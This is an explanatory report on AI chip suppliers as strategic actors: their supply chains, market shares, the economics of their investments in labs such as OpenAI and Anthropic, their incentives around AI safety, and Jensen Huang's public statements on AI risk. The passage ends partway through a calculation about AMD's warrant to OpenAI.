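# Chip suppliers as strategic actors with their own stakes in frontier AI

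## Who makes AI chips and how they reach the labs

Chip suppliers design accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, and sell them or rent them out. Nvidia is the largest, and the other large suppliers are AMD, Broadcom, Google, Amazon and China's Huawei. Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train models at or near the best available, are among the most demanding users of these chips. For years a supplier's role mostly ended with the sale. As of 2026, some suppliers also hold shares in labs, guarantee labs' leases, choose who receives chips first in a shortage, train their own models and lobby governments over regulation. These roles give suppliers influence over how fast frontier AI advances and how many labs can take part.

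Training a model mostly means multiplying very large tables of numbers over and over. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while an accelerator does many thousands at once. Nvidia's accelerators are called graphics processing units (GPUs) because the company first designed them for video games. Google's are called tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon's current line is called Trainium.

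### The path of one accelerator

Nvidia designs its GPUs, including Rubin, the newest it ships, but has no factory that could manufacture them, and neither does AMD. Broadcom helps clients make their own chips. It turns a client's plan into a design that a factory can produce, then delivers the finished chips. The best-known example is Google's TPU.

The design then goes to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of the world's advanced chips. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon discs by lithography, in which a machine projects a pattern of light onto a coated surface. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that produce it. TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, AMD and Google, so companies that compete to supply the same labs depend on the same production lines.

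Without memory close by, a processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. TSMC therefore mounts the processor and high-bandwidth memory side by side on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. The memory consists of stacked chips, and data travels only a few millimetres between it and the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. Smaller specialists supply the boards under the chips, package some of the parts and test them. In November 2026 Nvidia announced plans to expand capacity with six such firms, including Amkor, Ibiden and Unimicron, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, a reprint of the company's release.

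Contract manufacturers then build the packaged chips into servers. Nvidia's current system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a whole rack with 72 GPUs, general-purpose processors, and the cables and switches that connect them. The buyers are usually cloud companies. Some are hyperscalers, the few very large clouds such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Others are AI clouds (also called neoclouds), smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that buy accelerators to rent out. By mid-November, Vera Rubin racks were running at CoreWeave, Nebius, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

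Labs are last in the supply chain and often rent their chips. TechPowerUp's reprint describes Anthropic as getting access to Nvidia's newest chips through cloud providers. A third company, with its own plans for the chips, therefore commonly stands between the supplier and the lab. In the quarter to July 2026, hyperscalers accounted for $49 billion of Nvidia's $89 billion in data center revenue, finance chief Colette Kress told investors on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises accounted for the other $40 billion. Some of the chips sold to this second group also serve hyperscalers, which rent capacity from AI clouds when their own building falls behind.

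Ownership is more concentrated than these sales. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to another Epoch AI analysis, most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to frontier labs, although OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding capacity faster than the world as a whole. If they keep doing so, they will run out of share to take from other users, and their growth will depend more directly on how many chips the industry can make.

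### Why a lab cannot easily change supplier

Software is the oldest obstacle to switching chip suppliers. Engineers usually write a model in a general framework such as PyTorch, which runs each operation on the chip through a small program called a kernel. On Nvidia's hardware, these kernels are built on CUDA, a programming platform that Nvidia released in 2007 and supports only on its own chips. Labs also write their own kernels and tune them to the memory and layout of one generation of accelerator. A lab that switches suppliers has to redo this tuning and then check that training behaves the same on the new chips. AMD and Google offer software to help with the move, and code that stays within the framework transfers fairly easily. The expense comes from redoing the tuned code, which largely determines how much work a lab gets out of each chip.

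Published research gives a rough idea of how strong the habit is. The *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026*, from Air Street Press, an investment firm's publishing arm, counts the chips that researchers name in open papers and finds Nvidia still far ahead. Citations of AMD's accelerators grew quickly from a low base, rising from 251 in 2025 to 472 in 2026, as did those of Huawei's Ascend 910, which rose from 137 to 213. But many of these papers come from universities, and frontier labs publish little about their hardware, so the count is better evidence of which chips the labs' hires know how to use than of which chips the labs themselves use.

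Networking also ties a lab to its supplier. A frontier model trains on many thousands of accelerators, which have to exchange results at every step, and slow links leave expensive chips idle. Nvidia sells both the chips and the links. Its NVLink connections let the 72 GPUs in a rack work almost as one large chip, and its InfiniBand and Ethernet equipment connects the racks. A lab that replaces its Nvidia accelerators therefore also replaces much of the network and the software that divides work across it. Nvidia has opened this system slightly with NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies' custom chips connect to its racks. This gives customers with their own chip designs some freedom and lets Nvidia keep a sale it might otherwise lose entirely.

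Long lead times also make it harder for a lab to change suppliers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said on the Nvidia call that customers often have to secure land, power and a building shell two or three years ahead. Chip orders follow the same schedule. In the largest order Nvidia announced that day, Amazon's cloud division will install 2 million additional Nvidia GPUs between August 2026 and the middle of 2028. Nvidia in turn has promised its own suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) reports that demand for AI chips in general still exceeds supply, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026) reports that Kress said the same of Nvidia's products on 1 December. A lab that decides in 2027 to leave its supplier is therefore likely to find that other buyers have already reserved much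 of what the alternatives can produce.

Switching away from Nvidia is still possible. Google has trained its Gemini models on TPUs, so frontier training can work without Nvidia, at least for a company that has spent more than a decade on its own chips. On the August call, an analyst pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both designing custom accelerators, and that OpenAI had just presented one, Jalapeño, with claims that it beat Nvidia's previous generation. Huang answered that many such chips suit only inference, the running of a finished model, and only in one company's cloud, while Nvidia's serve every stage of a model's life and run anywhere. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his answer fairly describes where switching is easiest. Inference repeats a narrower set of operations than training does, so a lab can move it to new hardware with less rewriting of code. Most labs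 are more likely to add a second supplier over several years than to replace the first.

### Market shares

Unit sales are a poor measure of market share because one new accelerator can do the work of several old ones. Analysts therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents, based on the H100, an Nvidia GPU from 2022. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a graphic of shipments in the fourth quarter of 2025, makes this conversion using peak speeds at 8-bit arithmetic. It puts Nvidia at about 65.5% of the total for the suppliers it includes, and the other percentages below are calculated from its counts.

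| Supplier | Shipped in Q4 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

The table has no row for Broadcom because it counts the TPUs Broadcom delivers as Google's. Peak speed leaves out memory, networking and software, the things that keep customers with Nvidia, so the table may understate Nvidia's lead in useful work.

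The figures are almost a year old, and Google has many more chips now. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, an Epoch AI analysis, estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. That was about 65% more chips than in the previous quarter and twice the computing power, because the newer chips are more powerful. The quarter's shipments, equivalent to two million H100s, were also about double Voronoi's figure for Google at the end of 2025. Nvidia's data center revenue more than doubled in the year to October, though, so the TPU's growth does not by itself show that Nvidia has lost share.

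China is becoming a separate market. In the quarter to July, Nvidia's shipments to customers based there, made under US government licences, were less than 1% of its data center revenue, and the company assumes no sales of data center accelerators there in its forecasts. Analysts expect Chinese designs to supply 90% of the country's demand, with Huawei and Cambricon gaining most, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Nvidia's worldwide market share is therefore lower than its share where it can sell freely and higher than its share in China.

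### Nvidia's revenue and margin

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ended 25 October 2026, slightly more than double the figure a year earlier. Data centers brought in $107.6 billion, or 93%. The gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products, was 74.8%. Nvidia therefore had about $87 billion left after paying for the chips, memory, packaging and assembly. Operating expenses, including research, took $9.2 billion of that.

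Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72% this quarter, on revenue of about $130 billion. At the middle of that range, the drop would reduce gross profit by roughly $4 billion. Kress warned investors in August that memory prices had risen more than the company expected and would rise further. She expects the margin to settle at 72% to 73% in the following fiscal year, once price increases take effect, so Nvidia's customers will bear part of the cost of more expensive memory.

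Nvidia's revenue also grows with the amount of equipment it sells into each data center. The industry measures these sites by their electrical power, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Nvidia estimates that a gigawatt brought it about $18 billion in sales with the Hopper chips of 2022, $25 billion with the next generation, Blackwell, and now brings $40 billion with Vera Rubin. Huang put the full cost of such a site at about $60 billion, of which about two-thirds would go to Nvidia. These are a seller's figures for investors, and they describe potential sales. A customer who buys Nvidia's GPUs but another company's networking equipment pays Nvidia less.

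The quarterly figures are more provisional than usual. *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia missed the deadline for its formal filing after finding material weaknesses in its financial controls, meaning flaws serious enough that a significant error could go undetected. Nvidia says its auditor's earlier approval of those controls no longer holds. The company's leadership also changed twice in the same month. On 12 November 2026, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as chief executive and that Kress would lead the company for the time being. On 23 November, it announced that its board had reinstated Huang, with Kress remaining finance chief.

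### Sellers, integrated suppliers and upstream suppliers

The companies along this path have different stakes. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom make money from their accelerators only when someone else wants them. In August, Kress described Nvidia as a neutral partner to the AI clouds because it owns no cloud itself. Nvidia has a weaker claim to neutrality towards the labs, since it holds shares in several of them and publishes its own models.

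Google, Amazon and Huawei are integrated suppliers, which make accelerators and train leading models. Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI attributes that lead to its TPUs. Google can give each TPU to its own researchers or rent it to a competing lab, a choice that a company that only sells chips does not face. Google also still buys from Nvidia and rents out Nvidia's newest racks through its cloud.

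ASML, TSMC and the three memory makers are upstream suppliers. They make machines, parts or finished chips for other companies, and most of them earn money whether a lab picks a GPU or a TPU. The rise in memory prices was enough to cut the margin of the world's largest chip supplier, though few people outside the industry think of these upstream companies as having power over AI labs.

A lab could not quickly replace what any of these companies provides, so in principle each company could slow a lab down. But their revenue rises with how much computing labs buy, and some of them profit further if particular labs win. Do suppliers' interests lead them to speed up frontier AI, concentrate it in fewer hands, or restrain it?

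## What a chip supplier gains from more, faster and more widespread AI

Accelerators and AI models are complements, like printers and ink. When one gets cheaper or better, people want more of the other. A law firm that finds a use for a new model has to rent chips to run it, so the chip supplier profits from an improvement that a lab paid for. The profit on each sale is large. Nvidia (2026) reported a gross margin of 75.0% for the quarter to July.

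Cheaper models do not always increase chip sales, because some models get cheaper by needing less computing. Suppose engineers halve the computing needed for each answer, and the price per answer also halves. Chip demand then rises only if people ask for more than twice as many answers. If usage is proportional to price to the power −e, where e is the elasticity of demand, halving both multiplies chip demand by 2 to the power (e − 1). Chip demand therefore rises by 41% if e is 1.5 but falls by 29% if e is 0.5.

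Jensen Huang's account of the market implies a strong demand response. In a May 2026 conversation published by the Milken Institute (2026), he described a thousandfold rise in computing needs, multiplied by a hundredfold rise in the number of people who want to use AI. He also said that even GPUs Nvidia sold four or five years ago were rising in price. Huang has a commercial interest in citing large multiples, but if he is right about the price of old chips, it is useful evidence, because chips made redundant by efficiency would get cheaper.

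Nvidia also needs the growth to come soon. Its filing for the July quarter lists $279 billion of commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion three months earlier. About $267 billion of the new total falls due by January 2029. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of these agreements before it places firm orders, but if labs slowed down for two years, it could still owe suppliers for parts that few customers wanted.

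### Large buyers and cheap complements

A supplier's profit depends on who buys its chips as well as how many they buy. A large customer can press for a lower price because losing its order would hurt the supplier, and Nvidia has several such customers. Five direct customers owed 70% of the money Nvidia was due from customers in late July, according to the filing, and the largest owed 22%. Some of these may be server makers or distributors, so the figures do not show which cloud companies or labs end up with the chips. In *Jensen Huang*, a 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said the five largest cloud companies accounted for 60% of Nvidia's revenue. Huang did not dispute the figure but answered that most of those chips serve the cloud companies' own customers.

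A large buyer's best bargaining tool is a chip of its own. Patel suggested that such a chip could be much worse than Nvidia's and still save money, because the buyer would no longer pay Nvidia's margin of about 70%. Huang replied that the companies that help design custom chips earn margins of about 65%. At those margins, a chip that costs $100 to make sells for $333 from Nvidia and $286 from a custom-chip partner, a saving of 14%. This comparison assumes that the two chips cost the same to make and do the same work, and that the partner does as much of the job as Nvidia would. A buyer with its own design team could do some of that job itself.

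Huang also told Patel that the growth of Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium came entirely from Anthropic. He was playing down the competition and probably overstated Anthropic's role. But if he was roughly right, one lab's choice of hardware did much to establish two alternatives to Nvidia. A supplier with many medium-sized customers is less exposed to any one customer's choice. A shortage also protects the supplier, because a buyer that threatens to leave has few other places to go. Huang said it is good for an industry when demand exceeds supply.

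These facts lead to a strategy known as "commoditize your complement". A complement is a product that people use alongside a company's own, and the company tries to make it cheap, plentiful and interchangeable so that customers have more money left for its own product. Suppose a business will pay $1 for some AI work, of which 60 cents goes to computing and the lab keeps 40 cents as profit. If competition or a free model removes the lab's profit, the business can buy more work for the same dollar, or the chip supplier can raise its price. Nvidia publishes its own open models, which fits this strategy, although it has other reasons to publish them. Labs, in turn, want chips to be cheap and interchangeable, which is one reason for them to design their own.

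The strategy has a limit, because labs pay for new chips out of profits or money from investors, who expect profits eventually. If models became so cheap that no lab could earn back the cost of training one, the supplier would lose some of its best customers.

### When it pays to invest in a customer

Huang told Patel he had been slow to see how much money frontier labs needed from their suppliers. He said Google and Amazon invested early in Anthropic, and Anthropic used their computing in return. A supplier that buys shares in a customer can profit both from the shares and from the chips the customer buys with the money.

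Call the sum invested I. For each dollar of it, the supplier eventually recovers v dollars from its stake, and the customer spends s dollars on the supplier's chips. Only part of that spending is new business. Let a be the share of the purchases that would not have happened without the investment, and m the gross margin. The new business then earns a·s·m in gross profit for each dollar invested. Adding the value of the stake and subtracting the original dollar gives:

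gain = I × (v + a·s·m − 1)

The supplier breaks even when v = 1 − a·s·m. An ordinary investor, who sells no chips, breaks even only when v = 1. If the supplier invests $10 billion, with s = 0.8 and m = 0.75, the customer spends $8 billion on the supplier's chips, and the result depends on how much of that spending is new.

| Share of purchases that is new (a) | Gross profit from new sales | Stake must return | Per dollar invested |
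|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6 billion | $4 billion | 40 cents |
| 0.5 | $3 billion | $7 billion | 70 cents |
| 0 | none | $10 billion | $1.00 |

In the best case, the supplier can lose 60% of its stake and still break even, so it can accept a higher share price than a pension fund would, or back a lab that the fund would refuse. This advantage depends on the supplier's margin on chips. With a margin of 50%, the stake in the best case would have to return 60 cents per dollar, rather than 40, for the supplier to break even.

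The hardest number to know is a, and in a shortage it may be close to zero. If another customer would have bought the same chips at the same price, the investment changes who receives them but doesn't increase sales. *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决* (董, Dong), a Chinese news report on Huang's September interview with the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein, reports that he expects supply to overtake demand at some point, but not within two or three years. His forecast implies that an investment made now brings few extra sales at first. It makes more sense as a way to secure customers for the years after the shortage, or to keep a lab from moving to another supplier's chips.

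A sale taken from a competitor counts fully in the supplier's a but doesn't add to the world's computing power. Suppose Nvidia invests in a lab to get it to buy GPUs instead of TPUs. Nvidia gains the whole sale, but the lab trains at about the same pace as before. A supplier's investments can therefore be very profitable without speeding up AI, and the rule doesn't separate these investments from ones that do speed it up.

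The rule also leaves out tax, time and debt, all of which can move the result a long way:

- Nvidia expects a tax rate of 16% to 18% this fiscal year. At 17%, the $6 billion of chip profit shrinks to just under $5 billion, and the break-even return rises from 40 to about 50 cents if losses on the stake bring no tax relief.
- Chip sales often come years before the supplier can sell its shares. If it waits five years and could have earned 10% a year elsewhere, the 40 cents becomes 64.
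- A lab can borrow against new equity. If it borrows another $10 billion and spends 80% of the total on the supplier's chips, s doubles to 1.6. Should all of those purchases be new, they earn the supplier $12 billion, and it profits even if its shares become worthless. The lenders then carry much of the risk, unless the supplier has guaranteed the loan.

v and s are also not independent, because a lab that runs into trouble buys fewer chips just as its shares lose value. If it fails after spending half of the expected amount, the supplier in the example loses $7 billion of its $10 billion. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* that Nvidia bought $58.1 billion of other companies' stock in the nine months to October 2026. The analyst James Kisner told her that this left the company "double exposed" to a fall in AI spending.

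*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) makes a stronger charge against the hyperscalers that invest in labs. It argues that spending discipline disappears when the investor also sells the computing, because high spending brings the investor revenue and helps justify a higher valuation at the next funding round. The rule supports a weaker claim, that the supplier tolerates losses that would stop an ordinary investor. Without borrowed money, the supplier still loses if the stake returns less than 40 cents on the dollar, and it has to be more careful when few of the sales are new.

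### Which future suits which supplier

The same economics suggests how suppliers would rank different futures for AI, with 1 as the most profitable. In the table, a pure seller is a company such as Nvidia or AMD that earns nearly all of its AI profit from accelerators. The integrated supplier is one whose own lab is ahead, and the foundry is a manufacturer such as TSMC. The ranks are inferences, and some of the gaps between them are small.

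| Outcome | Pure seller | Integrated supplier | Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several rival labs | 1 | 2 | 1 (tied) |
| Widespread open-weight models | 2 | 4 | 1 (tied) |
| One dominant lab | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Strict licensing | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| A pause in training | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A supplier that only sells chips does best with several rival labs as customers, because each has to keep training to avoid falling behind and none is large enough to dictate prices. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models a partly similar case, in which a company supplies a foundation model to competing firms that adapt it for their own customers. The supplier's profit always rises when those firms compete harder on quality, but it can fall when they compete harder on price, because they then spend less on adapting the model. Chips are a different product, but the mechanism carries over fairly well,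 so labs racing to build the best model buy more accelerators than labs in a price war that reduces their training budgets.

A chip supplier gains almost as much from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, as from competition among several frontier labs. Open-weight models create thousands of small buyers who have little bargaining power and can run the models on any cloud, though these buyers rarely order a gigawatt of chips to train a new model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, seems to like both outcomes. In the company's August results, he said that one lab had been driving the buildout the previous year, but that there were now several frontier labs and a thriving supply of open models.

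One dominant lab would still buy many chips. But it could charge its users more and serve fewer of them, and no rival would force it to start the next training run early. It would also have the money and scale to design its own accelerator.

Strict licensing, meaning that a lab needs a government permit to train or release a powerful model, would leave fewer buyers and make them wait. The supplier's losses would depend on the terms. Required testing that takes months and uses large numbers of chips would replace some of the lost sales, but a cap on training compute would not. A pause would reduce sales further but not end them, because people would keep using existing models, which need chips to run.

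For an integrated supplier such as Google, the ranking depends on whether its own lab dominates. If it does, the supplier profits from both models and chips. Licensing is also more attractive to an integrated supplier than to Nvidia, because a company that can afford the permit gains protection from newcomers. Open-weight models are less attractive because they compete with the models it sells, although it can still rent out chips to run them. If another company's lab dominates, the integrated supplier loses its model business and its position becomes more like Nvidia's.

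A foundry cares mostly about how many advanced chips the world orders. TSMC loses little when a lab switches from Nvidia to AMD or Google, since all three are its customers. Even a dominant lab with its own chip would probably have TSMC make it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, scores market concentration at about 1,150 for the use of AI models and 8,100 for chip packaging, on an index where a monopoly scores 10,000. A foundry with so few competitors can be neutral about who wins. It has more reason to fear a boom that ends suddenly, because a new factory takes years to build and loses money when it stands idle. Huang told Patel that suppliers expand for Nvidia because they trust it to sell what they make.

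### Where safety enters

None of these rankings accounts for harm. If a lab's model helps someone attack a power grid, the supplier has already been paid, and most of the harm falls on the victims, which economists call an externality. The supplier takes account of only the part that affects its own business, through lost sales, lawsuits or new laws. Shareholders also cannot lose more than their shares are worth. Nvidia's market value was about $3.7 trillion on 18 November, so that is the most its shareholders could lose, even in a disaster that cost the world ten times as much.

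The part that comes back to the supplier could still be large. A disaster could lead governments to impose a pause, the outcome at the bottom of every column, and public anger could block data centers long before that. A supplier can protect itself by making AI safer or by persuading people that it is already safe. Persuasion costs less and doesn't reduce chip sales.

Safety measures also differ in how many chips they use. Tests, monitoring and defensive AI systems all run on accelerators, whereas smaller training runs and longer waits reduce sales. Economic incentives would therefore lead a pure seller's leaders to support testing and security, place responsibility on the labs, play down the chance of catastrophe and oppose a general slowdown.

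### What Huang has said about risk and slowing down

Huang has spoken more openly about this than most in the industry. Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI doomerism*, casts him as the main opponent of warnings that AI threatens human existence. His statements during 2026 match much, but not all, of the prediction.

Jensen Huang has consistently dismissed warnings of AI catastrophe. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* reports that he called predictions of human destruction within a few years irresponsible and unscientific. *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the same September interview he put the chance that the world would end in 2030 at 0%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had put the chance that AI causes societal collapse at 10% to 20%,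 and Huang told Klein that this estimate had no basis in research. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) points out that Hinton himself had called such figures a "wild guess". That is a fair reason to distrust Hinton's estimate, but it is an equally good reason to distrust Huang's 0%.

Huang has said different things about speed to different audiences. At the All-In Summit, a technology conference, he said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt it was out of control. Soon afterwards he told CBS that the industry should go as fast as it can, regardless of anyone else. In *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, Dina (2026) treats this as a reversal but was working from an excerpt. The fuller quotation in Hong's article is milder: "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should".

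The statements that fit the prediction least well come from the Klein interview. Huang said that a lab should not ship a product it cannot control, and that if labs cannot contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down", even though a closed lab buys no chips. Dina (2026), in *Don't ship the product*, also reports that he supported outside safety auditors. But he described containment as an engineering problem, which implies that labs can solve it and that nobody will have to close them. He also rejected a claim made in a letter from more than 1,300 lab employees, that competition keeps any company from slowing down alone. If he is right, no collective slowdown is needed.

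Much of the safety work he favours would use more of Nvidia's products. He told Klein that Nvidia spends about 80% of its effort on verification, while most labs spend 80% on capability, and that the labs will reverse that balance. He said the computing used for evaluation could grow tenfold. He described to Patel a future in which thousands of AI agents surround one powerful agent and keep it safe. Nvidia's potential profit doesn't make either idea wrong, and many safety researchers also want more evaluation. But he has said less in support of measures that would reduce computing.

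A chip executive's commercial interests are hard to separate from his beliefs about AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, reads Huang as a chief executive promoting his company's agenda. Huang in turn suspects that lab leaders who warn of doom have ulterior motives and want relief from existing antitrust and liability law. Both suspicions are reasonable, and an established lab could gain from rules that keep out newcomers. But a person who sincerely thinks AI is safe would also say most of what Huang says, and would be more likely than a worried person to spend decades building a company like Nvidia. Huang's statements are also weak evidence about other suppliers, especially Google, whose interests differ from Nvidia's.

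### Would a long-lived company be careful?

A company that expects to sell chips for decades has a reason to avoid ruining its own market. Nvidia's market value in November was about 17 times its annual profit, if the July quarter's profit of $54 billion, excluding investment gains, is typical. Most of that value therefore depends on profits that shareholders expect in later years, which a disaster followed by a ban could destroy. Some of Nvidia's conduct looks like an effort to protect its market. It formed the Open Secure AI Alliance with other companies to work on safety and security, and in October Hong described it as stepping in to prevent more breaches by AI agents.

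By a rough calculation, self-interest could justify a short delay in Nvidia's chip sales. Suppose that holding back chips would lower by one percentage point the chance of a disaster that wipes out the company's entire value. That reduction would be worth 1% of $3.7 trillion, or $37 billion, to shareholders. At a margin of 75%, Nvidia earns that much from about $49 billion of sales, which is five and a half weeks of revenue at its October pace. Self-interest could justify a longer delay if customers bought the chips later, but it would not justify giving up a year of sales unless the reduction in risk were much larger. Leaders who believe the risk is zero would have no such reason to delay.

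Competition further weakens the argument that suppliers should be careful out of self-interest. If one supplier holds back, labs can buy from others, so the supplier loses the sale while much of the danger remains. AMD, with about 5% of shipments at the end of 2025, would give up revenue and prevent very little. Nvidia, with about two-thirds, would prevent more and has more to lose from a ban. The argument is strongest for companies that nobody can quickly replace, such as ASML and TSMC, but they sell to chipmakers and are further from the labs' decisions about what to train.

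## Shares and warrants between suppliers and labs

When a supplier buys new shares in a lab, cash goes to the lab and part of it later returns as payment for chips, usually through several other companies. Suppose a supplier pays a lab $10 billion for shares. The lab uses most of the cash to rent computing from a cloud company, the cloud company orders servers, the server maker orders accelerators, and the supplier records a sale. This can take a year or more, and at each step some of the money goes to electricity, buildings and other companies' profits.

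The supplier doesn't record the $10 billion as an expense, because it has exchanged cash for shares, which are also an asset. It does record the money the lab spends on its chips as revenue. If the lab spends $6 billion and the gross margin is 75%, the supplier reports $4.5 billion of gross profit. Its cash has still fallen by $5.5 billion, because it paid $10 billion for the shares and $1.5 billion to make the chips, and received $6 billion. Critics call this circular financing. The sales are real, since the supplier delivers chips that the lab uses, but sales figures alone can make the supplier look healthier than it is.

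A supplier can also give a customer a warrant, which is the right to buy the supplier's own shares at a fixed price, often close to zero. If the price is one cent and the shares trade at $200, the customer can buy them, sell them and keep almost $200 per share. The supplier pays no cash, but its existing shareholders bear the cost because each of them then owns a smaller fraction of the company. The customer usually earns the shares as it installs more chips.

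### Nvidia and OpenAI

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Nvidia would release the money in stages, about $10 billion per gigawatt, as OpenAI installed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. At Nvidia's current estimate of $40 billion in sales per gigawatt, the investment would have covered a quarter of OpenAI's bill. A discount of the same size would have cost Nvidia the same amount without giving it any shares.

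Letters of intent rarely bind either side, and Nvidia warned investors that November that a final contract might never follow. Its eventual investment was much smaller. *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia committed $30 billion in February 2026 as part of a $110 billion funding round. The sum no longer rose with each gigawatt OpenAI installed.

Huang said in March 2026 that the full $100 billion was probably no longer possible because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Nvidia had also begun to see credit as the labs' main difficulty. On the Nvidia call in August, Kress said that the labs had plenty of customers but could not yet borrow as cheaply as large, established companies or secure decades-long infrastructure contracts on their own. A guarantee addresses that problem more directly than a purchase of shares, because lenders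 can rely on Nvidia's credit instead of the lab's. That month Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease and power payments in Ohio. This raised its possible exposure to OpenAI above the original $100 billion, although Nvidia pays under the guarantee only if OpenAI defaults.

OpenAI's orders did not shrink along with the investment. Kress put OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing, compared with 10 in the letter, so Nvidia's equity investment per gigawatt fell from $10 billion to $2.5 billion. OpenAI probably wanted most of these chips anyway, but it is less clear whether it could have paid for them without the guarantee.

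### Nvidia and Anthropic

In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. Nolan (2026) also lists these commitments. Anthropic in turn promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Nvidia said Azure ran Claude on Nvidia's systems, so Anthropic's payments would go to Microsoft before any reached Nvidia.

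A year later, Nvidia bought another $10 billion of shares when Anthropic went public. Anthropic (2026) reports that the public offering raised $93.5 billion at $83 a share, and that seven companies bought a further $26.0 billion of shares at the same price in a private placement, a sale to chosen buyers outside the public offering. All seven help supply Anthropic's computing. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates each company's purchase from the final prospectus. The percentages below cover only the shares bought in the placement.

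| Buyer | Paid | Share of Anthropic | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | 0.91% | TPUs and cloud computing |
| Nvidia | $10.0 billion | 0.91% | GPUs |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | 0.23% | GPUs |
| Broadcom | $1.0 billion | 0.09% | Leased chips |
| Micron | $1.0 billion | 0.09% | Memory |
| Microsoft | $1.0 billion | 0.09% | Cloud computing |
| TSMC | $0.5 billion | 0.05% | Chip manufacturing |

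Nvidia's second $10 billion looks more like new money than payment of the $10 billion it promised in 2025. The financial website SmartAsset records that Anthropic's February 2026 funding round, nine months before the flotation, already included part of the investments that Nvidia and Microsoft had announced. If so, Nvidia had spent some of the first $10 billion by then, and at least part of the second must be additional. Cape Fear Advisors infers from the matching sums that Nvidia was paying what it had promised, but labels the connection as its own.

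The prospectus language quoted by Cape Fear Advisors fits this reading. It describes Google's purchase as exercising an existing option and AMD's as meeting part of an earlier commitment, but Cape Fear Advisors quotes nothing similar about Nvidia. In September, *Nvidia may put $10bn into Anthropic's IPO* (Stanciuc, 2026) also described Nvidia as still considering the purchase, which suggests it was not an obligation. Nvidia has therefore probably invested well over $10 billion in Anthropic, and $20 billion if it also paid the 2025 commitment in full.

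Some of Anthropic's spending may reach Nvidia through smaller cloud companies. Anthropic has reportedly agreed to a $35 billion lease with Lambda, an AI cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips and is partly owned by Nvidia. Nvidia would then own part of both companies and would also have sold the chips.

Broadcom's $1 billion of shares is much smaller than the credit it gives Anthropic. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes a contract under which Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of notes, a form of IOU, instead of cash rent for chips. Cape Fear Advisors puts the total rent at about $125.2 billion over five years, so the notes could cover a third of it. They normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter instead of paying. A note left unpaid for five years would grow by 56%. Broadcom hands over no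 cash under this contract, but the credit supports its sales far more than its shareholding does.

Nvidia also backed xAI, Elon Musk's lab, before Musk's rocket company SpaceX absorbed it. SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026, and Dina reports that Nvidia's holding was worth $21 billion at the end of that month. The value of that stake now depends on SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses as well as its AI models.

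### AMD's warrant as a price cut

AMD needed customers more than Nvidia did, and it used its own shares to win one. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install six gigawatts of AMD accelerators, and AMD granted it a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI gains the right to buy the shares in portions, the first with the first gigawatt and the others as it buys more accelerators. AMD's share price also has to reach a series of targets, rising to $600 for the last portion.

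For OpenAI, the warrant works like a discount. At $200 a share:

160 million × $200 = $32 billion

$32 billion ÷ 6 gigawatts = about $5.3 billion per gigawatt

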